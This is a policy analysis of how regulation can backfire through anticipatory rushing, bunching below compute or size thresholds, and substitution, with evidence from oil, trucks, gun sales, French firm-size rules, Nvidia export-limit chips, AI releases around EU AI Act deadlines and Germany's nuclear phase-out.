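Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would act more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the difference between those groups was negligible (a Cohen's d of −0.03, where 0.2 is conventionally small). People chose unsafe development more often at 10 percent than in either of the other groups, with effects of 0.34 and 0.32.

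The evidence for even that difference is weak. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people had behaved in the first two. Its members were also more often South African (69 percent, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group). The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for participants' backgrounds and the influence that paired players have on each other.

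The lack of change between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent is surprising. If players had to be either safe or unsafe for a whole race of nine rounds, the expected length, the assurance-game formula implies that safety would be worthwhile at a maximum risk of 60 percent only if the opponent was at least 68 percent likely to be safe. At 90 percent, that threshold falls to 3 percent. But real participants could mix their choices. A single unsafe move is enough to beat an opponent who is always safe, and over nine rounds it carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback even when the maximum is 90. The game may therefore have left people a low-risk way to cut corners.

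The opponent's previous choice predicted behaviour much better than the level of risk did. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen unsafely. The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. Being ahead was associated with safer choices only after both players had chosen safely, and that result was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. In a simpler version, the estimate was weakly in the opposite direction. All these patterns come from exploratory analyses. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had AI models play the same game and reports that they used more extreme strategies than people did, so AI players are a poor substitute for larger human samples.

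Han, Pereira and colleagues had modelled a similar race in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. When the prize is close and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, everyone is better off if all develop safely once the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. But developers settle on safety only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Between these levels, developers keep racing even though it leaves them all worse off. With five competitors, the upper level rises to 94 percent.

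Based on the model, one would expect behaviour to change sharply between a risk of 60 percent and one of 90 percent, but no such change occurred in the experiment. This does not refute the model, because the two games differ in their prizes and timing, but it does not support the idea that people become careful once danger passes a calculable threshold.

Han and colleagues also examined disasters that harm even the careful competitor, which the experiment left out. This danger made little difference in short races but slightly increased unsafe development in long ones, because caution is worth less to a developer who will suffer from a rival's disaster anyway.

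## Acceleration ahead of expected rules

Anticipatory acceleration, or hurrying to get ahead of an expected rule, can happen without competition. A company with no rivals would still have reason to finish a model this year if it expected a costly requirement next year, much as shoppers buy before a tax rise.

### The green paradox

The best-known version comes from climate economics, where Hans-Werner Sinn argued that policies meant to reduce future demand for fossil fuels can lead the owners of those fuels to extract them sooner. He called this effect the *green paradox*.

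Suppose a barrel of oil would earn its owner $60 today, and money in the bank earns 5 percent a year. The $60 would grow to $98 in ten years, so the owner leaves the oil in the ground only if they expect it to earn at least $98 by then. If they come to expect climate policy to hold the price to $80, selling now is better. Other owners reason the same way, their extra oil pushes down today's price, and people burn more oil.

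Sinn (2015) shows in *The Green Paradox* that an expected policy speeds up extraction only if it tightens quickly enough. A tax that costs an oil owner $10 a barrel today and $12 in ten years gives the owner a reason to wait, because $12 in ten years is worth only about $7 now. If the tax will rise to $30, which is worth about $18 now, the owner does better by selling early. Sinn calls the paradox weak if warming speeds up for a while, and strong if the policy also moves the world further from an efficient rate of extraction.

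Sinn thinks the green paradox explains why fuel prices stayed low for decades after the 1980s, but many other things affect fuel prices over such a long time. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) uses daily data instead. In 2009 and 2010, while Congress debated the Waxman-Markey bill to cap American emissions, people could bet on the bill's chances in a prediction market. Oil futures fell on days when the bill became more likely to pass, and the effect was larger on days when the odds changed sharply. Those changes mostly followed committee meetings scheduled well in advance, so oil prices are unlikely to have caused them.

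Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2 percent, and that the debate alone added about one day's worth of consumption in total. The bill never became law, so it did not directly reduce consumption to offset that increase. In *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2017) similarly found that coal futures rose when the Senate's effort collapsed, and estimated that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, roughly 0.2 percent of annual American emissions. Norman and Schlenker point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened in the same week as the collapse, which makes it hard to separate their effects on fuel prices.

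A fall in price does not always lead to more pollution. The US Acid Rain Program, signed into law in November 1990, capped power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions from January 1995. That gave mine owners four years to sell coal before the cap made it less attractive. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) compared plants that the first phase would cover with similar plants that already faced federal limits. Coal prices on the spot market, where buyers pay the going rate, were about 9 percent lower in 1990–1992 than in the previous three years. Yet the plants facing the new cap did not buy more coal overall than the others, and they switched to cleaner coal on the spot market as early as 1991.

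Most plants bought their coal under contracts that lasted about ten years, so they could not benefit much from the lower price. Plants that bought more than 40 percent of their coal on the spot market did increase their purchases. Di Maria and colleagues conclude that the mechanism probably operated but that market conditions and other regulations prevented a green paradox.

### When hurrying pays

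A developer deciding whether to release a model early can compare two amounts. Let p be the chance that the rule arrives and C the cost that an early release would avoid. Let V be the value of waiting, which is what the developer gains by releasing at its own pace, with more testing and fewer faults. Hurrying pays when

p × C > V

If a developer faces a 60 percent chance of a rule that would cost it $100 million, moving early to avoid the rule is worth $60 million on average. If waiting is worth $40 million, the developer hurries, but it would wait if the chance of the rule were below 40 percent.

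The developer gives up V whether or not the rule takes effect, so a bill that fails can still cause a rush. C includes only the costs that the developer avoids by hurrying. If the rule will apply to models already on the market from the same day and in the same way as new ones, releasing early avoids none of the compliance costs, however high they are.

AI models differ from oil in two ways. Selling a barrel of oil today leaves one fewer to sell later, but a developer that releases one model early can still release another later, so a rush could add releases as well as bring them forward. However, developers that are already racing have little time left to cut from their schedules, and much of that time may be for safety testing.

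### When hurrying raises total risk

Rushing releases out before a rule takes effect raises total risk if the rushed releases add more hazard than the rule removes from later ones. Suppose developers plan six releases for the period after a rule begins. Each would carry a cumulative hazard of 0.010 without the rule and 0.004 with it, so the rule removes 0.036 in total if nobody rushes. If some developers cut testing to release before that date, the hazard of each rushed release rises to 0.015.

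| Case | Hazard added by rushing | Hazard removed from later releases | Change in total hazard | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rushes | 0 | 0.036 | −0.036 | 0 |
| Two releases rushed | 0.010 | 0.024 | −0.014 | 0.61 |
| Four releases rushed | 0.020 | 0.012 | +0.008 | 1.22 |
| All six rushed | 0.030 | 0 | +0.030 | 1.83 |
| Two rushed, rule never arrives | 0.010 | 0 | +0.010 | Undefined |

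The rule backfires if developers rush four of the six releases. But if rushing changed only a release's date and not its danger, each rushed release would carry the usual risk of 0.010, and even rushing all six would only cancel the rule's benefit. A rule that takes effect can backfire only if the rushed releases are more dangerous or more numerous than they would have been without it.

The harm from rushed releases is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of a lasting rule, because the benefit continues after the single rush. If the rule covered 30 releases instead of six, and developers still rushed four, total hazard would fall by 0.136. The worst case is when developers rush to beat a rule that legislators then abandon or soon repeal.

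### Buying before a deadline

In 2001, American regulators settled strict emission standards for heavy trucks, to take effect in 2007. Industry analysts and truck makers expected the standards to add $7,000 to $10,000 to the price of a truck. A rush to buy before such a rule can be hard to measure, because sales also vary with economic growth, oil prices and the season. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) allowed for these factors in a model of monthly sales from 1991 to 2015. Buyers bought about 4,000 more trucks a month than the model predicted in the seven months before the standards took effect, and about 4,700 fewer in the seven months after. Average sales were about 14,400 a month. The rise and the fall were statistically indistinguishable in size, which suggests that buyers bought trucks earlier but did not buy more overall.

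The dates in this study are a problem, though. It dates the start of the standards to July 2007, but in March of that year Smith and Lockridge (2007) reported in *2007 Truck Market* that the new rules had already led buyers to shift purchases from 2007 into 2006. Industry analysts put the shift at around 55,000 trucks. Most of the seven months that the study treats as the rush therefore fall in the period when the industry expected the slump.

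Other studies disagree about whether there was a rush. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before an earlier standard. The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks around four sets of standards and found little evidence of a rush. Environmental groups commissioned that study, and an industry analyst quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking called its conclusion nonsense. Truck buyers probably did rush, but nobody has established how large the effect was.

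Even a large rush might not have made the air dirtier. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins' model, the extra trucks lower freight prices, so owners retire their oldest and most polluting trucks sooner. Net emissions could rise or fall.

*Anticipation Effects in Vehicle Markets* (Chen, Tebbe and Weber, 2026) provides more recent evidence from Swedish registration records. The government announced a rise in road taxes on high-emission vehicles seven months before it took effect, and households and firms brought forward their purchases of these vehicles. Most of the effect was a change in timing, but there were also some extra purchases that would not otherwise have been made.

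### Cutting down the woodpeckers' trees

Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner may not damage the habitat of a protected species that lives on the land. If the species only lives nearby, the owner may legally destroy the habitat before the species arrives. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and in the mid-1990s protecting the trees for a single colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber, so C in the decision rule was high. V was low because southern pine is usually most profitable to cut at 30 to 35 years, before it is old enough for nests, so cutting early cost commercial growers little.

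In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. They compared plots with different numbers of woodpeckers nearby, controlling for the age and value of the timber. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 percent chance of being cut if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 percent chance if there were many. They estimate that the extra cutting destroyed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies.

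A rough offset ratio can be calculated for the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers. The lost habitat could have held 21 to 67 colonies, while about 84 colonies lived on private land that the Act protected. If all 84 would have disappeared without the Act, the ratio is between 0.25 and 0.80. If the Act saved only half of them, the upper estimate would mean the Act backfired. But the lost habitat may have been in pieces too small or isolated for woodpeckers to use, which would lower the ratio.

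The effect may also have been temporary. In a later study, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had loosened the rules, and in 1995 it introduced "safe harbor" agreements, under which owners who protect their existing woodpeckers face no further restrictions if more arrive. These changes may have removed the incentive to cut early, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they did.

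Other landowners have behaved similarly. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) gives a preferred estimate that the Act sped up development of land marked as habitat by roughly a year. Lueck and Michael also cite a 1999 newspaper report that after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands that year, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland within a few months as they normally did in a year.

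### Guns after Sandy Hook

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Many Americans bought guns because they expected new restrictions, but the restrictions never came (The Washington Post, *Surge In Gun Sales After Sandy Hook Led To Spike*, 2017). The economists Phillip Levine and Robin McKnight linked the roughly 3 million guns bought over the following months to 57 additional accidental deaths, 18 of them among children (The Washington Times, 2017). Accidental gun deaths rose by 27 percent overall and by 64 percent among children.

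Newswise reports that Levine and McKnight found deaths rose when gun sales did, and rose more in states where sales had risen more. This makes it unlikely that a nationwide change unrelated to gun sales caused the increase. The estimate leaves out suicides and homicides.

It is less clear how many people bought guns because they expected a law, since a mass shooting also makes people want to protect themselves. *Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations* contrasts these two motives. The extra deaths are good evidence that a sudden rush to buy something dangerous can kill people, but weaker evidence about how much of the rush an expected rule caused.

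### Nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium

In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States then carried out 37 tests in Nevada in about seven weeks, though many were small safety experiments. The Soviet Union, which had paused its own testing in March, resumed at the end of September and continued into early November.

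The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 55 nuclear tests in 1957, 116 in 1958, and then none until September 1961. At the 1957 rate, they would have carried out 165 tests from 1958 to 1960, so the moratorium probably reduced testing overall despite the rush before it. The comparison is rough, because testing might have grown without a moratorium and the United States had planned many of its 1958 tests before Eisenhower's announcement. It also counts small and large explosions equally.

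### AI releases around August 2025

The European Union's AI Act gave AI developers a reason to release models before 2 August 2025. Since that date, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU left these duties unchanged when it simplified the Act in 2026. But developers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet them, so releasing a model just before the duties began could give its developer two more years to comply.

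Major releases that summer came both before and after the deadline. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. GPT-5 was OpenAI's most important model of the year and missed the deadline by less than a week, which suggests that OpenAI did not value the extra time much.

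There are good reasons why it might not have been. The European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, and any company planning another model would soon need to comply anyway. Commission guidelines also treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, so some of the August releases may have qualified for the 2027 date.

A modest rush would be hard to detect because there are so few large models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate of about 30 publicly available models above the Act's computing threshold in April 2025. If developers released an average of two such models a month at random times, about one month in seven would have four or more releases by chance.

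Companies may release models close together just before a law takes effect for reasons other than the law. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released leading models between 18 November and 11 December 2025, shortly before California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI was responding to Google's new model, and all three companies already published safety reports much like those the law requires, so they had less reason to rush.

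No known study has shown that a developer rushed to release an AI system before a rule took effect. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few AI rules have given developers much to gain from an earlier release. A forecast should therefore include some chance of a rush, but there is no AI data for estimating how large that chance is.

### Stockpiling chips

Buyers of AI chips can gain by ordering before an expected restriction, because they can keep using the chips they already have. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American export controls. About $1 billion worth was due that year and the rest in 2024. That October the United States restricted the A800, the main chip in the orders. The Information reported another surge in early 2025, when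 Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips in three months. The United States began requiring licences for the H20 that April.

These orders are better evidence of anticipation than any AI release, but they don't measure it. Chinese companies also wanted chips because demand for AI was growing quickly, and some of the orders were never filled.

Stockpiling also differs from rushing a release, because buying a chip early doesn't make it more dangerous. A stockpile delays the effect of an export control and so reduces its benefit. The control would backfire only if stockpiling led to more dangerous development than unrestricted sales would have, for example by giving companies more computing power during a critical period.

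### Dated rules that could test the effect

Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies in the White House accord had agreed to have their safety teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord applies to companies, not to individual models, so a model released in December gets no lasting exemption. A company might prefer to release a model before its auditor arrives, but the incentive is small, so a lack of rushed releases would be weak evidence of how developers respond to costly rules.

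A bill that takes effect long after it passes would be a better test. The SAFE AI Act, a draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of the act would take effect 18 months after it became law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer. That could be enough time to train and release a new model before such limits applied.

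If a bill like this passed, researchers could look for the same pattern as studies of trucks did, a rise in releases before the date and a fall after it, and compare developers that the law covers with those it doesn't. They would also need to know how long each company tested its models, since a model released a month early with full testing adds much less risk than one released on time with half the testing. Companies would have to record their planned release dates and testing periods before the bill passed, because afterwards it would be hard to tell a rushed release from one that had always been planned for that date.

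### Removing the incentive

The most direct solution is to apply the rule to existing models from the same day as new ones. An early release then avoids nothing, so C is zero. This works well for duties such as monitoring and incident reporting, which a developer can start at any time. It works less well for duties about how a developer trains a model, because existing models have already been trained. Legislators can give existing models a short grace period for those duties. The EU's two-year period is long for AI, since a developer may replace a model before the period ends.

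A rule can also apply to companies instead of individual models. If every large developer must have an outside auditor, the release date of any one model doesn't affect whether the rule applies.

Giving companies shorter notice of a rule leaves them less time to rush ahead of it. When the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, it first gave exporters 30 days, then told Nvidia within a week that the restrictions on its chips applied immediately. Short notice works better for a ban on sales than for a requirement to run complicated safety tests, which developers need time to prepare for.

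Where notice is necessary, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in the standards or giving credit for early compliance. If the $100 million cost in the earlier example arrived in four steps of $25 million, moving a release ahead of any one step would save only $15 million on average, less than the $40 million value of waiting, so the developer would not hurry. However, phasing in the standards would delay full protection.

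Regulators can also ask for plans before the rule begins. Before the Acid Rain Program started, power plants whose states had to approve their compliance plans in advance reduced the sulphur content of their coal more than other plants did. An AI regulator could require developers to file their testing plans during the notice period, which would make it easier to see if they later cut the testing short.

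## Numerical thresholds and what developers do near them

Rules that apply only above a certain size give developers a reason to build something smaller. French firms take on new legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and AI developers take on new duties in the European Union when they train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Those slightly above a threshold can avoid the duties by slightly reducing their headcount or training compute, so an unusual number of cases may collect just below it, an effect economists call *bunching*.

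A developer loses little profit by using slightly less computation than it planned, because it plans to stop at the point where extra computation no longer pays for itself. Suppose that cutting the computation for a planned model by 10 percent costs the developer $1 million in profit, and that the loss grows with the square of the cut, so that a 30 percent cut costs $9 million. If complying with the duties that apply above 10^25 operations also costs $9 million, every developer planning a model between 10^25 and about 1.43 × 10^25 operations makes more profit by cutting it to 10^25. A developer planning a model of 5 × 10^26 operations would have to cut 98 percent of the computation to avoid the duties, which would lose it far more than $9 million, so it complies. A threshold therefore distorts the choices of developers near it and hardly affects the size of the largest models.

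### Measuring bunching

*Bunching* (Kleven 2016), a review of the method, distinguishes two kinds of incentive. At a *kink*, the cost of further growth starts to rise more steeply, as when a higher tax rate applies to each extra dollar of income. At a *notch*, the total cost jumps. Most regulatory thresholds are notches, which should produce an excess of cases just below the line and a shortfall just above it.

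To measure the effect, researchers count the cases in narrow bands of size and fit a smooth curve to the bands far from the threshold. The curve estimates how many cases each band would contain without the rule. If the estimate is 20 models just below the threshold and 18 just above, but the actual counts are 29 and 9, then about nine models have probably moved from above the threshold to below it. An excess below the threshold with no shortfall above it would suggest another cause, such as a habit of choosing round numbers.

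One of the best-studied thresholds is in France, where a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and meet several other requirements. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that the number of firms in French tax records drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. There are more firms than expected from about 46 employees up to the threshold, and fewer from there to about 59. Firms also tend to stay just below the threshold. Of those with 49 employees, 12 percent had exactly 49 two years running, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52. From the shape of the distribution, Garicano and colleagues inferred that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They estimated the loss to the economy at about 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3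 percent if wages could fall freely.

But firms report their own size on tax forms. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated firm size from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms reporting too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at a true size of 50. Firms with 51 or 52 employees were especially likely to report exactly 49, which is hard to explain as an accident. Reported size also predicted whether a firm had a works council. About 25 percent of firms reporting just under 50 employees had one, compared with 60 percent of those reporting 50 or more.

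Garicano and colleagues considered false reporting but doubted that it explained much, because of the penalties. They also found a smaller drop at 50 in one count based on payroll data. The recalculation by Askenazy and colleagues is more convincing because it reproduces the exact measure required on the tax form. A longer paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), concludes that the threshold may have had only limited effects on firms' growth. Many firms apparently avoided the duties by under-reporting their size rather than by staying small.

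AI developers also calculate their own training compute, so a cluster of reported figures just below 10^25 operations would not prove that anyone had trained a smaller model.

### The AI thresholds

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notifying the European Commission, testing for and reducing serious risks, securing the model, reporting serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
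| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | A published report on each new model and reports of critical safety incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's frontier AI law | 10^26 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Amended in 2026 to resemble California's |
| President Biden's executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Telling the government about training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

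Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that developers who crossed the American or European line would spend "a lot of time dealing with government agencies". The American part of that prediction failed when President Trump revoked the order that set the American line. In Europe, the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

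Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a developer can contest the classification with evidence that the model lacks those capabilities or poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so staying under it does not guarantee an exemption.

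The number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April it had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

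### Why lawmakers count computation

Lawmakers want to regulate dangerous capabilities, but they often need to know which models to examine before anyone has tested them. Heim (2024) argues in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that training compute is a useful first filter. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and developers can estimate the amount before training starts. Cloud providers can help verify it without seeing a developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

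Heim also considers training compute hard to manipulate. A developer could lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model less capable in general, but training with less compute usually produces a weaker model if the methods stay the same. If that holds, a developer that stays below the threshold to gain an exemption gives up some capability, and the public gets a safer model.

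A fixed compute threshold keeps matching the same level of capability only if training methods stay the same, and they have not. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that better algorithms help language models about as much every nine months as doubling the computation would. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^25 operations in mid-2024 would need about 1.6 × 10^24 two years later.

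Regulators could deal with this steady progress by periodically lowering the threshold. In a 2025 article, the research group Epoch AI and members of a policy team at Google DeepMind described a harder problem. When the EU drafted its law, 90 to 99 percent of training computation went into *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since added *reasoning training*, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step and can add far more capability per operation than pre-training.

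Epoch AI's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. The reasoning training probably used less than 10 percent of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training. Yet scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, which adds nothing to training compute. The comparison also relies on guesses about training compute, because OpenAI has not published the amounts.

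A fixed threshold for training computation can become both too strict and too lenient. As spending grows, it covers more models that are no longer exceptional, while newer methods let other models reach the same capabilities while staying below it. Epoch AI still sees some value in counting computation, because the most capable models will probably remain among the most expensive to train. Heim likewise wants the threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, not to settle how dangerous a model is.

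### Chips designed to an export limit

The clearest case of a company designing an AI product to fit under a legal limit involves chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score is based on how fast a chip calculates and how many bits each number has. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits.

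By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100. Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's test, so it clearly reduced the speed to stay within the limit.

| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (GB per second) | Covered by the 2022 limits | Covered by the 2023 limits |
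|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The Commerce Department revised the rule in October 2023. The new version stopped using the data exchange rate, added a limit on processing power relative to a chip's area, and required exporters to notify the department before selling some chips that fell just below the main limits. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned an AI chip around a particular cut-off, she would restrict it "the very next day". Nvidia nevertheless designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 is just below a limit of 2,400 in the new rule. The United States did not require a licence to export it until April 2025.

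Nvidia made chips just below the limit in both rounds, but its customers lost much more processing performance in the second. The H800, which DeepSeek used to train its model, kept the H100's full processing score. The H20 has only about 15 percent of that score, which makes it much worse for training, though its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. Designing chips to stay just under a limit weakens a rule less when the limit applies to a feature that buyers badly need.

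### Whether developers have kept models below a threshold

No developer is publicly known to have kept an AI model below a compute threshold for legal reasons. This is weak evidence that none has, because developers now rarely publish their training compute and have little reason to disclose such a motive.

Many models fall below the thresholds for reasons unrelated to regulation. The published size of DeepSeek's V3 model and its training data imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek's limited supply of chips and more efficient training methods are enough to explain the figure. A developer that wanted only to avoid the EU's duties could have used about three times as much computation. DeepSeek seems to have influenced EU policy instead. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the company's success led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold.

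The two explanations predict different patterns. More efficient methods should reduce computation for models of many sizes, including those far from a legal threshold. Avoiding the threshold should produce an excess of models just below it and a shortfall just above it. If the Commission raised the threshold, the excess should move with it. Models from developers that do not sell in Europe should show no such pattern at 10^25.

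Public data are too poor for this test. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 operations partly by looking for ones whose benchmark scores matched those of models known to be above or just under that threshold. This is a reasonable way to find large models, but it cannot detect bunching, because an unusually efficient model below the threshold looks the same as a larger one above it. Errors in the compute estimates also blur any bunching. In their model of French firms, Garicano and colleagues show that the excess of firms just below the size threshold becomes almost invisible if the typical error in measured size is about 50 percent instead of 15.

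Chance is a problem too, because there are so few large models. If a fitted curve predicts five models in the band just below the line, random variation alone will put nine or more there about 7 percent of the time.

Audited records of training compute would help most, provided they covered models both above and below the threshold. The EU requires notification only for models above it, although most developers of smaller general-purpose models must also record their training compute and show it to the regulator on request. Even a clear spike in audited figures just below the threshold would leave the motive uncertain for any single model. Researchers would also need the developer's original plans to see whether it had intended to train a larger model and why it stopped.

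### When staying below the line adds risk

Staying below a threshold can lower risk, leave it unchanged, or raise it. A developer may train a weaker model that is safer, in which case the rule has reduced risk without anyone having to comply with its duties. It may train a model that the rule does not cover but that is as dangerous as the one it would have built anyway. The rule can backfire only in the third case, where the developer reaches the same capability by a more dangerous route and adds risk that would not have existed without the rule.

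Suppose developers plan ten models slightly above a threshold, each with a cumulative hazard of 0.010. The duties would lower each model's hazard to 0.006, so the direct effect is a total reduction of 0.040. The table shows what happens if the developers of two of these models stay below the threshold instead.

| What the two developers do | Hazard of each of their models | Change in total hazard | Offset ratio |
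|---|---|---|---|
| Comply after all | 0.006 | −0.040 | 0 |
| Train a safer, weaker model | 0.005 | −0.042 | −0.05 |
| Train an equally dangerous model | 0.010 | −0.032 | 0.20 |
| Take a more dangerous route | 0.013 | −0.026 | 0.35 |

If all ten developers trained equally dangerous models below the threshold, the rule would achieve nothing, but it would not backfire. It would backfire if at least six of the ten took the more dangerous route.

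Developers who cut training compute only slightly will mostly end up with a model about as dangerous as the one they planned. A model trained with 1.0 × 10^25 operations is hardly weaker than one trained with 1.1 × 10^25, yet it may be exempt from the testing. A large cut is more likely to make a model safer, but the developer has to give up more, so fewer will choose it.

Developers could also stay below a threshold in more dangerous ways, though this has not been documented. A developer might rely on a training method that needs less computation but that it understands less well. It might also cut back on safety training if a law counted the computation used for it towards the threshold. The EU counts computation intended to enhance a model's capabilities, which arguably excludes training done purely for safety and so avoids that incentive.

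Lawmakers can also reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. If duties increase in steps, a developer gains less by stopping just short of any one step. Epoch AI suggests regulating some risks at the company level, which would make the size of any single model less important. California's $500 million revenue test already does this in part, and a company would have to give up sales to stay below it.

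## Substitution after restrictions on nuclear power and other technologies

A developer that trains a slightly smaller model to stay under a threshold is still doing much the same thing, but other restrictions lead people to switch to a different fuel, drug or way of travelling. The harm from this substitution depends on how much of the activity moves and how dangerous the alternative is.

Suppose a restriction removes R units of an activity, each carrying a hazard of h. The direct effect is R × h. If a share s of those units moves to an alternative that is k times as dangerous, the alternative adds a hazard of s × R × k × h. Dividing the added hazard by the direct effect gives

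offset ratio = s × k

If 30 percent of a restricted activity moves to an alternative that is three times as dangerous, the added risk is 0.9 times the risk removed, so the restriction still helps a little. If 40 percent moves, the ratio is 1.2 and the restriction backfires. The break-even share is 1/k, where k is how many times as dangerous the alternative is.

| Danger of the alternative (k) | Share that must move before the restriction backfires |
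|---|---|
| 0.5 | Even a complete move cannot cause backfire |
| 1 | More than 100% |
| 3 | More than 33% |
| 10 | More than 10% |
| 65 | More than 1.5% |
| 800 | More than about 0.1% |

When there are several alternatives, the offset ratio is the sum of s × k over all of them. Using no replacement is also an alternative, and it can be dangerous.

### What replaced the reactors

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within months Germany permanently closed eight of its seventeen reactors, and it closed the last three in 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates how much electricity other power plants would have generated if the reactors closed in 2011 had kept running. It uses a machine-learning model trained to predict each plant's hourly output from electricity demand,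 fuel prices, renewable output and transmission limits, and compares the model's predictions with and without the closures.

Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues estimated the social cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2019 working paper had estimated a cost of about $12 billion and roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year, so the size of the harm is less certain than its existence.

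The estimated effect of Germany's 2011 decision to close its reactors also depends on the baseline. A 2002 law already required Germany to close them all by about 2022, and the government extended their lives only a few months before Fukushima. An estimate that assumes the reactors would otherwise have kept running therefore includes some closures that the 2002 law would have caused anyway.

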